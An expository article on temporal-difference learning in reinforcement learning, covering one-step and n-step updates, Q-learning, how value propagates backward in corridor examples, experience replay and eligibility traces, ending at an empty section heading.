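# How Temporal-Difference Bootstrapping Carries Long-Range Value into Short-Horizon Learners

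## What a value estimate is and how a one-step update uses it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns how to act from numerical rewards. It tries actions, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. This is hard when an action's consequences are delayed. For example, a chess move can lose a game forty moves later, but the reward for the move itself does not reflect the loss. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods that handle delay by keeping a running prediction of future reward and correcting each prediction against the next one.

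A learner of this kind may use only one observed reward in each correction. Its learning usually still reflects rewards beyond the next step, because the correction also includes a prediction of later rewards.

### States, rewards and returns

At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ, a description of its situation, and takes an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number, and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. The agent picks actions according to its policy π, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as separate games, and each episode ends in a terminal state, after which there is no more reward. Other tasks continue without end. The theory relies heavily on the assumption that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future (the Markov property).

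What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. At γ = 0.9, ten extra steps of delay cut a reward's weight to about 35%. A reward of 1 on every step forever gives a return of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This return is the discount horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. At γ = 0.99, the rewards after the hundredth step still hold about 37% of the total weight, so the horizon is not a cutoff. Only γ = 0 gives a sharp cutoff, because the return is then just the next reward. Training on that return is myopic optimization.

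A value function gives the expected return under a given policy. V(s) is the expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Both are averages because the environment and the policy may each involve chance. The task and the policy determine the true value. A value estimate is the learner's current approximation of it, stored in a table or a neural network. A learned value function used to train or guide a policy is called a critic.

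An agent with the exact Q for the best possible policy could act optimally over the long run without any lookahead, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in the current state. A decision rule can therefore consider only the current state's actions while using values that account for later rewards.

### Waiting for the return, or using the next prediction

The obvious way to learn V is to wait. The agent visits a state, lets the episode run to its end, adds up the discounted rewards, and moves its estimate for that state toward the total:

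V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side", and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. This update is called Monte Carlo learning. The return Gₜ is an unbiased sample of the value the learner is estimating, but it is affected by every chance event between time t and the end of the episode. The learner also has to wait until the episode ends to compute it, so in a task that never ends, the full return is never available.

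Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, named temporal-difference (TD) learning and gave the first formal results about it. In his opening example, a forecaster predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. A Monte Carlo learner waits until Saturday and then corrects all the week's predictions at once. A TD learner corrects Monday's prediction on Tuesday. If the forecast was 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, it raises the prediction for days that resemble Monday, regardless of whether it then rains on Saturday. Bootstrapping means forming a target from a current estimate instead of from rewards the learner has not yet observed. Sutton traced the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to adjust the earlier one.

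A value estimate can be a better training target than the actual outcome, as Sutton shows with a board game. The learner knows from long experience that a certain bad position leads to a loss 90% of the time. It then reaches a new position, passes from there into the bad one, and happens to win. Monte Carlo learning pairs the new position with a win, the only outcome that has followed it. A TD method pairs it with the bad position's 10% chance of winning, which is much nearer the truth because the lucky finish had nothing to do with the new position.

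Sutton also shows how the example can favor Monte Carlo. Suppose the bad position usually leads to a loss but always leads to a win when reached from the new position. Then the TD estimate is wrong and the Monte Carlo estimate is right. The Markov property fails here because two situations with different futures look the same to the learner. A bootstrapped estimate can learn about the distant future only through the description of the next state, so it cannot reflect a distinction that this description omits.

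Sutton proved that, where the state is adequate, the one-step method's predictions converge in expected value to the correct ones. The proof covers sequences that are sure to end and predictions that are linear in the features of the state, provided that the features of different states are linearly independent and the step size is small enough. He also showed that with repeated passes over a fixed batch of data, the one-step method settles on the estimates that would be exactly right if the frequencies of transition between states in the batch were the true ones. Monte Carlo learning instead settles on the estimates that best fit the outcomes in the batch, which are a worse target for predicting new episodes. This doesn't imply that the one-step method learns faster from each pass through the data, and Sutton did not claim to have proved that.

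### The one-step update

In its usual form, with rewards along the way and a discount factor, the one-step TD update is

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The one-step TD update replaces the return Gₜ in the Monte Carlo update with Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁), the observed reward plus the discounted value estimate of the next state. This sum is the TD target, and the TD error is the target minus the current estimate, V(Sₜ). If the next state is terminal, its value is 0 and the target is the reward alone.

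Suppose an agent moves from a state with an estimated value of 4 to one with an estimated value of 5, and collects a reward of 1 on the way. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the TD error is 1.5. A step size of 0.1 moves the first state's estimate from 4 to 4.15. Of the 5.5 in the target, 1 came from observation and 4.5 from the learner's own table of estimates.

The update above estimates how good a policy is. To find a good policy, the learner needs values for actions. Chris Watkins introduced the best-known method, Q-learning, in 1989:

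Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Here maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. The target is therefore calculated as if the agent will always choose the action with the highest estimate from the next step on, even if its next action is actually random. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of that policy from data that a different policy produced. With a table of values, a suitably shrinking step size and γ below 1, Q converges to the values of the best possible policy, as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

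### Why one reward per update is enough

The long future enters through repetition of the same small equation. Suppose learning has settled, so that the update leaves V unchanged on average. Then V is a fixed point of the update, and in every state

V(Sₜ) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁)]

where E stands for the expected value. The equation mentions one reward. But it holds in the next state too, so V(Sₜ₊₁) equals the expected value of Rₜ₊₂ + γV(Sₜ₊₂), and one can put that in its place:

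V(Sₜ) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²V(Sₜ₊₂)]

After k substitutions, the right side is k real rewards plus a remainder, γᵏV(Sₜ₊ₖ). If γ is below 1 and the values are bounded, the remainder shrinks toward zero as k grows. At γ = 0.99, the weight γᵏ is 0.37 after a hundred substitutions and about 0.00004 after a thousand. In the limit, V(Sₜ) is the expected discounted sum of all future rewards. The same argument works for Q-learning if the best action is taken at each later step.

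Each update enforces agreement only between two neighbouring states, so no single update performs this expansion. But if the values agree everywhere, they must account for all future rewards. This argument covers only the end point, not how long the learner takes to get there or whether a neural network, which cannot set the value of each state separately, gets there at all.

Agreement between neighbouring estimates is also not enough without rewards, as Samuel's program shows. As Sutton describes it, the program made each position's evaluation match the next but never adjusted the last position of a game to the actual result. There was no discounting, so successive evaluations only had to be equal, and giving every position the same score would satisfy that condition. Samuel included a fixed term for the difference in pieces to discourage such useless solutions, but the adjustable terms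 could still cancel it. Although the program came to rival human masters, it got worse during some long stretches of play against itself, and Samuel revived it by setting its largest weight back to zero. He thought this had moved it out of a local optimum. Sutton suggests that the program may instead have drifted toward evaluations that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning. The discounted update with observed rewards can't have this problem at its fixed point, because if every reward is zero, the only bounded solution is zero everywhere. Any long-range value in the fixed point therefore comes from rewards the learner received.

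### Three quantities behind the word "short"

People call a learner short-horizon for several reasons, and the reasons have very different consequences.

One is the reward window n, the number of observed rewards in the target before a value estimate takes over. The one-step update has n = 1. With a larger n the target is

Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

and if the window reaches the end of the episode, the estimate drops out and Monte Carlo learning is back. This is the same expression that the unrolling produced, so when the data come from the policy under evaluation, every choice of n has the same fixed point. The window affects how fast value travels and how noisy the targets are. It does not shorten what the final estimate represents. There is one condition, which is easy to miss: an estimate has to take over where the window ends. A learner that adds up n rewards and then simply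 stops is blind to everything afterwards.

The discount factor changes what the estimate represents, because it is part of the definition of the return. Sutton described it as the parameter that sets how much the emphasis is on short-range or long-range prediction. At γ = 0, the term γV(Sₜ₊₁) is zero whatever V contains, so the target is Rₜ₊₁ alone and even an excellent critic would make no difference to the training.

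The third quantity is less visible: the source of the value estimate in the target. In the plain update the source is the learner's own current estimate, which changes as learning goes on. It might instead be a critic from an earlier training run, or a score that a person assigns. The arithmetic of a single update looks identical in all these cases. The fixed point does not. Let U be an outside estimate that never changes. The learner then settles at

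V(Sₜ) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γU(Sₜ₊₁)]

and the unrolling stops after one step, because nothing forces U to agree with the rewards that come later. The learner's value now contains one real reward plus whatever U happens to contain, good or bad.

### The two-action example

A small task can distinguish these cases. From the starting state, the agent can take action A or action B. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B gives a reward of 0 and leads through three more states, where the agent has no choices to make and receives rewards of 0, 0 and finally 10.

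In one-step Q-learning with γ = 0.9, the last state before the payment ends up with a value of 10, the one before it 9, and the one before that 8.1. The target for B in the starting state is then 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The target for A is 1, so the learner ends up choosing B, even though the immediate reward for B is always 0. The learner needs to explore to get this result, because if all estimates start at zero, A looks better as soon as the learner has tried it, and B's estimate can rise only if the learner keeps taking B occasionally.

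With γ = 0 the same learner compares 1 with 0 and chooses A. No amount of further experience alters this.

Suppose γ is still 0, but someone who knows the task adds to each reward an estimate of the value of what follows. The estimate is 7.29 for B and 0 for A, since nothing follows A. The learner is still myopic in the strict sense, because it trains each action only on its immediate reward. But B's immediate reward is now 7.29, so the learner chooses B again. The table compares these cases with two others that differ in the reward window.

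| Reward window and discount factor | Source of the value estimate | Target for A | Target for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1, γ = 0.9 | the learner's own estimate | 1 | 7.29 | B |
| n = 4, γ = 0.9 | none needed, the episode is over | 1 | 7.29 | B |
| n = 3, γ = 0.9 | none, later rewards ignored | 1 | 0 | A |
| n = 1, γ = 0 | none | 1 | 0 | A |
| n = 1, γ = 0 | an outside estimate inside the reward | 1 | 7.29 | B |

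The learners in the first and last rows have the same targets and make the same choice, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them in this task. They would behave differently if the final reward dropped from 10 to 0. The first learner's estimates would fall one state after another until it switched to A, while the last learner would keep choosing B until someone revised the outside estimate. The last learner would also have chosen A if the outside estimate had put B at 0.5, even with the reward of 10 still available.

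The example also shows that the discount horizon alone doesn't determine which rewards affect a choice. B is worth more than A whenever 10γ³ is greater than 1, which is true for any γ above about 0.46. At γ = 0.5, the discount horizon is two steps and the large reward comes on the fourth, but B is still worth 1.25 compared with 1 for A.

A system can also represent long-range value without acting on it. Suppose a program learns the values in this task twice, at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0, and picks its actions using the second set. It stores the correct value of 7.29 but still takes A. So even if we know a system is "short-horizon", we still need to find out whether a value estimate enters its targets or its rewards, where that estimate came from and at what discount factor, and whether the choice of action depends on it.

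## A corridor with one reward at the end: how fast one-step updates carry value backward

Once a one-step learner's estimates settle, they account for all later rewards. How long they take to settle depends mainly on the step size and the order of the updates, and we can calculate it using a very small task.

In every episode, the agent walks through the same corridor of states in the same order, and the only reward is a 1 on the last step. Without discounting (γ = 1), the true value of every state is 1. All estimates start at 0, and the learner updates each state's estimate as the agent leaves it. Let state k be the state k steps from the reward, so the agent collects the reward as it leaves state 1.

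### Constant step sizes

With a step size of 1, each update replaces the old estimate with the target. In the first episode, only state 1 has a non-zero target, because only its target includes the reward. In the second episode, state 2 has a target of 1, because the estimate for state 1 is now 1. The estimate for state 3 stays at 0 in that episode, because the agent left state 3 before the estimate for state 2 changed. Value therefore moves back one state per episode and reaches state 10 in episode 10.

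For a smaller step size α, let Vₖ(m) be the estimate for state k after m episodes. The update is

Vₖ(m) = (1 − α)Vₖ(m−1) + αVₖ₋₁(m−1)

where V₀ stands for the reward and is always 1. The same equation describes a biased coin. Suppose that each toss comes up heads with probability α, and consider the chance of at least k heads in m tosses. If the last toss is tails, the earlier m−1 tosses must contain k heads. If it is heads, k−1 are enough. The two quantities also start from the same values, so Vₖ(m) is exactly the probability of at least k successes in m trials of chance α.

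With k = 10 and α = 0.1, the estimate stays at 0 for nine episodes and becomes 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, in episode 10. It is about 0.02 after 50 episodes, passes half the true value in episode 97, and reaches 0.94 after 150. In general, the delay is close to k/α episodes, here 100, which is the average number of tosses needed to get k heads from a coin that lands heads with probability α. Doubling the distance therefore roughly doubles the delay.

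### A step size that shrinks

When rewards or transitions are random, a constant step size keeps the estimate moving with each new sample, so many convergence proofs require a step size that shrinks over time. A natural choice is 1/i on the i-th update of a state, which makes the estimate a plain average of all its targets so far. This would be ideal if the targets were fixed, but in bootstrapping the early targets were computed when the next state's estimate was still 0, and the average gives them the same weight as the later, better ones.

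The coin argument still works, except that toss i now comes up heads with probability 1/i. The expected number of heads after m tosses is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about ln m + 0.58. The number of tosses needed to get k heads therefore grows like eᵏ, so each extra step of distance multiplies the delay by about 2.7.

| Distance k | First non-zero estimate, α = 0.1 | Episodes to half value, α = 1 | Episodes to half value, α = 0.1 | Episodes to half value, step size 1/i |
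|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 | 47 | 57 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 | 97 | about 8,700 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 20 | 197 | about 190 million |

Near the reward, the shrinking step size works at least as well as the constant one. At a distance of 20, the shrinking step size is useless in practice, even though the estimate still converges to the right value.

### Is TD learning exponentially slow?

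*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) argues that TD learning has a basic problem with delayed rewards, and proposes a method that reassigns a late reward to the earlier actions that contributed to it. Part of its argument is that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its initial error grows exponentially with the delay.

Their theorem assumes that all estimates start at 0 and that the only reward comes at the end of the episode. The state-action pair i steps before the last one then cannot receive its first update before episode i, and that update is αⁱ⁺¹ times the reward. This matches the corridor result, with k = i + 1. The theorem also covers eligibility traces, which let one TD error update many earlier states at once. For λ below 1, the error's effect on a state k steps back shrinks as (γλ)ᵏ.

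All of this concerns the size of an update, so it doesn't support the claim about the number of updates. In the corridor with α = 0.1, the first update at distance 10 is 10⁻¹⁰, but later updates are far larger because the neighbouring estimate has grown. State 10 reaches half its true value by episode 97, after 970 single updates at ten per episode. In general, the number of updates is about k²/α, which is quadratic in the delay k.

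Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They cite an earlier analysis by Beleznay, Grobler and Szepesvári, which found exponential slowness for the 1/i step size but only "superquadratic" growth for a fixed step size when the agent always follows the same path. They then say that their claim is about the general case, in which the agent's path is random.

Randomness alone does not make the delay exponential again. Suppose the agent starts each episode at a random point in the corridor, so the learner updates state j in only a share pⱼ of the episodes. In expectation, the chance of success at that stage falls from α to αpⱼ, and the average delay becomes the sum of 1/(αpⱼ) over the states on the way. If all ten starting points are equally likely, that is about 290 episodes for state 10, compared with 100 when the agent always starts at the far end. The delay becomes exponential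 only if the agent visits some state exponentially rarely, which can easily happen but is an exploration problem.

The experiments in *RUDDER* don't separate the two. In one, the agent moves on a 31 × 31 grid with a bomb d steps from its starting point. If it visits the bomb, it has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. Each move toward the bomb carries a small penalty, and each move away earns a small reward. The learners chose a random move 20% of the time. Over 100 trials at each delay, a version of Q-learning with eligibility traces fell behind RUDDER by a factor that grew exponentially with d, which the paper presents as support for the theorem. But Monte Carlo learning, which doesn't pass values from state to state, also fell behind at a rate that looked exponential, so slow bootstrapping can't be the whole explanation. The small rewards probably contribute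 by teaching a learner to walk away from the bomb. It would then reach the bomb only through a run of random moves, and such runs become exponentially rarer with distance.

So the claim is right for the 1/i step size. For a constant step size, it is wrong in the corridor, and the theorem does not prove it elsewhere.

### Convergence rates for Q-learning

*Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) studies how the step size affects the convergence time of Q-learning in general. This time is polynomial in the discount horizon 1/(1−γ) when the step size is 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, but exponential when it is 1/t. The paper proves with a simple example that no better analysis could remove the exponential dependence.

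The corridor suggests why such a small change matters so much. With step size 1/i^ω, the expected number of heads after m tosses grows like m^(1−ω) instead of ln m, so the delay grows like a power of k. At ω = 0.8 the delay grows like k^5, which is steep, but half value still takes only about 180 episodes at distance 10 and 2,600 at distance 20. With step size 1/i, it takes 190 million episodes at distance 20.

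A longer discount horizon slows learning even in a task with no corridor. If a single state always leads back to itself, its estimate appears in its own target, so the i-th update, with step size 1/i, removes only a fraction (1−γ)/i of the remaining error. After m updates, the error is roughly proportional to 1/m^(1−γ). Each halving of the error therefore multiplies the total number of updates needed by about 1,000 at γ = 0.9 and by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, at γ = 0.99. With a constant step size of 0.1, the error at γ = 0.99 halves about every 700 updates.

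Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, had derived the same exponent for Q-learning in general, but multiplied by R, the frequency of the least visited state-action pair divided by that of the most visited one. The error bound shrinks as 1/t^(R(1−γ)) when R(1−γ) is below 1/2, which is always true for γ above 1/2. Uneven visits therefore slow learning in the same way as a longer horizon. At γ = 0.9, a learner that visits its least visited pair a tenth as often as its most visited one has the same exponent as a learner at γ = 0.99 that visits all pairs equally.

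### The order of updates

The corridor calculation assumed the learner updates states in the order the agent visits them. That is the worst order for carrying value backward, because the learner updates each state just before the next state's value changes.

Suppose instead that the learner waits until the episode is over and updates the states from last to first. With a step size of 1, the reward reaches the start of a corridor of any length after a single episode. With a small step size, the benefit mostly disappears. Vₖ(m) is then the probability of at least k successes in m + k − 1 trials, so reversing the order saves only k − 1 episodes. For k = 10 and α = 0.1, reaching half the final value takes 88 episodes instead of 97. In either order, each state takes only a tenth of the change in its neighbour, so the change shrinks tenfold with each state it passes through.

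Episodic backward update, a method for learners that use neural networks, avoids this loss. It calculates the targets for a whole stored episode from the end to the beginning, basing each one fully or partly on the new target of the next state, before it adjusts the network. If the corridor learner used the next state's new target in full, every state would have a target of 1 from the first episode on, and even the most distant state would reach half that value in 7 episodes. However, this makes the targets resemble Monte Carlo returns, including their noise.

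### Replaying old experience

In experience replay, the agent stores its transitions (the state, action, reward and next state of each step) and trains on them repeatedly. Suppose the corridor learner stores one walk of ten steps and then updates on transitions drawn at random from it, with α = 0.1. State 10 reaches half value after about 970 draws, almost exactly the number of updates in 97 ordinary episodes. The agent has walked the corridor once instead of 97 times, although value travels no further per update. This saving is useful because in most applications experience is harder to get than computation.

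One-step updates carry value backward even more slowly when most of the stored experience is irrelevant. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Prioritized Experience Replay* with a task called the Blind Cliffwalk. It is a corridor of n states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward, the wrong one ends the episode with no reward, and reaching the end gives a reward of 1. They filled the memory by running all 2ⁿ sequences of actions, only one of which reaches the reward. They then counted how many Q-learning updates it took to bring the mean squared error below 0.001, with n between 2 and 16, a step size of 1/4 and γ = 1 − 1/n.

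At n = 16 the memory holds 131,070 transitions, and only one contains the reward. A learner that draws at random samples that transition once in 131,070 updates on average. Each of those samples closes a quarter of the gap between the last state's estimate and the reward. The estimate therefore takes about half a million updates to move two thirds of the way to its true value, and the estimates for earlier states depend on it.

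Schaul and colleagues compared random replay with an oracle that always picks the transition that most reduces the overall error. No real learner could use this oracle, because it requires the true values. They also tested a practical rule that stores each transition's most recent TD error and replays the transition with the largest one. The numbers of updates differed by multiple orders of magnitude, and the oracle's advantage over random replay grew exponentially with n. The practical rule also needed far fewer updates than random replay. All three learners had the same experience and used the same one-step update, so the differences came entirely from the choice of what to replay.

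This rule can slow the spread of long-range value because its stored priorities go out of date. When the learner raises the estimate of one state, the TD error of the transition leading into that state also rises, but the transition's stored priority stays the same until the learner replays it. The paper notes that if all estimates start at exactly zero, unrewarded transitions go to the bottom of the queue and stay there until the errors elsewhere have almost vanished. Small random starting values avoid this. The paper also describes a more direct remedy, in which the learner follows a large update by raising the priority of the preceding transition in the stored episode, so that the information can keep moving backward.

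Large TD errors can also come from chance. If a lucky reward produces one, the learner replays that transition repeatedly, and its estimate drifts toward the lucky outcome. In general, replaying some transitions more often than they occur changes the fixed point as well as the speed of learning. The full method therefore draws transitions at random, with probabilities that increase with their error, and makes smaller updates for those it draws more often. This correction is partial at first and becomes complete by the end of training.

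Schaul and colleagues tested prioritized replay on Atari games. They added an early version to the deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learner that estimates action values with a neural network. This version gradually returned to uniform random replay by the end of training, instead of shrinking the updates of frequently drawn transitions. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the median over 49 games rose from 48% to 106%, and 41 of the games improved. They added the full method to Double DQN, a stronger variant, and the median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128%. With the better of two priority rules, the learner matched the median performance of plain Double DQN after 38% of the training time. These scores come from one training run per game, and they don't show how much of the gain is due to faster backward movement, since the method also ensures that the learner replays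 each new transition at least once. Replay can't carry back a reward that the agent has hardly ever received, and in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, scores stayed between 0% and 1% with or without prioritization.

Other researchers have since used the Blind Cliffwalk to test their own replay schemes. For example, *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (2021) multiplies each TD error by a "need" term based on a learned prediction of which states the agent will visit, since a large error isn't worth correcting in a state the agent will never see again.

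### Neural networks and states never visited

In a table of value estimates, a state's estimate changes only when that state is updated. A neural network computes all its estimates from the same weights, so one update can change the estimates for many states.

The extreme case is a learner that uses a single adjustable number as its estimate for every state. In the corridor, the first reward raises all the estimates by α, and even the most distant state reaches half its true value after 7 episodes instead of 97. One number is enough here because the true value is 1 everywhere in the corridor. If there were also a side room that contained no reward and that the agent had never entered, its estimate would rise toward 1 too, and nothing would correct it until the agent went in.

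Real networks fall between this learner and a table. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (*Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning*, 2021) note that training a deep network on one input changes its output for virtually every other input. They found that, as training went on, the value estimates of recently seen next states drifted considerably in neural networks but very little in linear models whose features each respond only to a small region of states.

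This measurement shows that estimates change without direct updates, but not that they become more accurate. In a task where similar-looking states have similar futures, these changes can save a great deal of time. They can also spread errors, which is a serious problem in long tasks, and they shift the targets while the learner is still training toward them. Many systems therefore calculate their targets from a delayed copy of the network, although Bengio and colleagues point out that this slows learning. Schaul and colleagues designed the Blind Cliffwalk to rule out the helpful kind of spreading by alternating which of the two actions was correct from state to state. The very large differences they found there may therefore overstate how much replay order helps a network that generalizes well.

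### A far-sighted learner that has not finished learning

Value takes time to reach early states, so a learner with a long discount horizon can at first behave exactly like a myopic one. In the earlier example, action A pays 1 at once, and action B leads to a reward of 10 on the fourth step, which makes B worth 7.29 at γ = 0.9. If the learner uses one-step Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 and updates states in the order it visits them, its estimate for B after m tries is 7.29 times the probability of at least four successes in m independent trials, each with a success probability of 0.1.

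After 20 tries the estimate for B is 0.97, and the learner still prefers A, whose estimate is close to 1. After the 21st try the estimate for B is 1.11, and the learner switches. If the learner picks one of the two actions at random in a tenth of the episodes and otherwise takes the one with the higher estimate, it tries B about once in 20 episodes, so the switch comes after roughly 420 episodes. Anyone who tested the learner before then would see it choose A almost every time, as a learner with γ = 0 does. The switch would look sudden, although the rewards, the discount factor and the update rule had not changed.

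The difference appears in the estimates before it appears in behaviour. After 20 tries of B, the estimated values along its path, starting from the state next to the reward, are 8.8, 5.5 and 2.6, followed by 0.97 for B itself. With more training, they approach 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. A learner with γ = 0 also learns that the state next to the reward is worth 10, but its other three estimates stay at 0 however long it trains.

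After 200 episodes, the learner has tried B about ten times. If someone turned off the random choices at that point, the learner would keep choosing A no matter how much longer it trained, even though B is worth seven times as much under its discount factor.

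## The 19-state random walk: n-step returns, lambda-returns and eligibility traces

A one-step update moves a distant reward back by only one state at a time. A learner can speed this up by including more observed rewards in each target, but each extra reward also adds randomness to the target. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto measure this trade-off on a 19-state random walk in their reinforcement learning textbook.

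The walk has 19 states in a row. The agent starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it steps off one of the ends. Stepping off the right end gives a reward of 1, stepping off the left end gives −1, and all other rewards are 0, with no discounting. The agent has no choices to make, so the learner only has to predict the value of each state. The true value of a state is the chance of finishing on the right minus the chance of finishing on the left. It rises in steps of 0.1, from −0.9 in the leftmost state to 0.9 in the rightmost. Episodes last 100 steps on average.

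### Which window did best

The n-step return is the target with a reward window of n:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(Sₜ₊ₙ)

Sutton and Barto tried windows from 1 to 512 steps, doubling each time, with many step sizes for each. They measured the root-mean-square error over the 19 states after every episode and averaged it over the first 10 episodes and 100 repetitions. They used the same walks for every setting. The estimates start at 0, which gives an initial error of 0.55.

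The lowest error, about half the starting error, came from n = 4 with a step size near 0.4. The one-step method did best with a much larger step size, while windows of 16 or more steps needed a much smaller one.

The best step size falls as the window grows because the target becomes noisier. Suppose that all the other estimates are correct and the agent is in the middle state, whose value is 0. The one-step target is then 0.1 or −0.1, so its standard deviation is 0.1. After four steps the agent has typically drifted about two states, and the standard deviation is 0.2; for a window of 16 it is 0.4. The Monte Carlo target is always 1 or −1, so its standard deviation is 1.

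With a constant step size α and independent successive targets, an estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of √(α/(2−α)) times that of the target. At α = 0.4 this factor is 0.5, so the estimate is typically off by 0.1 with n = 4 and by 0.5 with Monte Carlo learning. Reducing the Monte Carlo error to 0.1 requires a step size of about 0.02, which is too small to learn much in ten episodes. Monte Carlo learning does even worse in practice, because the agent passes through the middle state ten times in an average episode and all ten updates move the estimate toward the same outcome.

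Long windows partly make up for this by carrying value back faster. In the corridor with one reward at the end, a one-step learner with α = 0.1 needs an average of 100 episodes to carry value back ten states. The average is 30 episodes with n = 4, because value moves back in three jumps instead of ten, and 10 episodes for a Monte Carlo learner.

### The lambda-return

Instead of choosing one window, a learner can average over all of them. The lambda-return does this with weights that shrink by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, for each extra step:

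Gₜ^λ = (1−λ)[Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …]

The factor 1−λ makes the weights add up to 1. The lambda-return equals the one-step target at λ = 0 and approaches the Monte Carlo return as λ approaches 1. Every n-step return that reaches the end of the episode equals the Monte Carlo return, so the Monte Carlo return receives all the remaining weight.

A reward k steps ahead appears in every n-step return with n ≥ k. The weights of those returns sum to λᵏ⁻¹, so after discounting, the reward's weight in the lambda-return is (γλ)ᵏ⁻¹. The estimate for the state k steps ahead has a weight of (1−λ)λᵏ⁻¹γᵏ. In a task that never ends, the weights on all the estimates sum to γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ). The table gives these weights for γ = 0.99.

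| Target | Weight on the 1st reward | Weight on the 10th reward | Weight on the 50th reward | Total weight on value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| n = 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.90 |
| λ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.004 | 0.91 |
| Monte Carlo | 1 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0 |

A λ of 0.9 depends on value estimates about as much as a ten-step window does. On the random walk, the lambda-return did slightly better than the best single window. The best λ was again intermediate, around 0.8, and the best step size again fell as λ rose.

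The earlier two-action task provides a four-step episode to work through. Action B leads through three more states and brings rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10, with γ = 0.9. After 20 tries with one-step updates, the estimate for B is 0.97, and the estimates for the three states after it are 2.6, 5.5 and 8.8. On the 21st try, the learner could use any of four windows for its update of B, or average them with λ = 0.5:

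| Window | From observed rewards | From the value estimate | n-step return | Weight at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 2.6 | 2.34 | 0.5 |
| n = 2 | 0 | 0.81 × 5.5 | 4.46 | 0.25 |
| n = 3 | 0 | 0.729 × 8.8 | 6.42 | 0.125 |
| n = 4 | 0.729 × 10 | none | 7.29 | 0.125 |

The lambda-return is 4.00, of which 0.91 comes from the reward of 10 and 3.09 from the estimates. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for B rises from 0.97 to 1.27, compared with 1.11 after a one-step update.

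### Eligibility traces

Calculated directly, the lambda-return is inconvenient, because the learner has to wait for the end of the episode and remember every state on the way. An eligibility trace gives the same result step by step. The learner keeps one number e(s) for each state. At every step, it multiplies all these numbers by γλ and adds 1 to the number for the current state:

eₜ(s) = γλeₜ₋₁(s) + 1 if s is the current state, and γλeₜ₋₁(s) otherwise

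It then calculates the ordinary one-step TD error, δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ), and uses it to update every state in proportion to its trace:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜeₜ(s)

This method is TD(λ), which Sutton introduced in his 1988 paper. To see why it matches the lambda-return, suppose that the values stay fixed during the episode. The lambda-return at one step is related to the lambda-return at the next:

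Gₜ^λ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(1−λ)V(Sₜ₊₁) + γλGₜ₊₁^λ

Subtracting V(Sₜ) from both sides and regrouping gives

Gₜ^λ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γλ[Gₜ₊₁^λ − V(Sₜ₊₁)]

The bracket has the same form as the left side, one step later, so we can expand it in the same way until the episode ends:

Gₜ^λ − V(Sₜ) = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The lambda-return correction for a visit to a state is a weighted sum of the one-step TD errors from that visit onward. Each TD error δₖ has weight (γλ)ʲ in the correction for a visit j steps earlier. If the agent visited state s several times, δₖ counts once for each visit, and the weights add up to the trace eₖ(s). Summing αδₖeₖ(s) over the episode therefore gives the same total change to the value of s as updating it toward the lambda-return from each visit.

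In the example, the four TD errors are 1.37, 2.35, 2.42 and 1.2, and γλ is 0.45. The weighted sum is 1.37 + 0.45 × 2.35 + 0.2025 × 2.42 + 0.0911 × 1.2 = 3.03, which is the difference between 4.00 and 0.97. Methods that train a policy with a critic often use this sum to score actions, under the name generalized advantage estimation.

### What true online TD(λ) repaired

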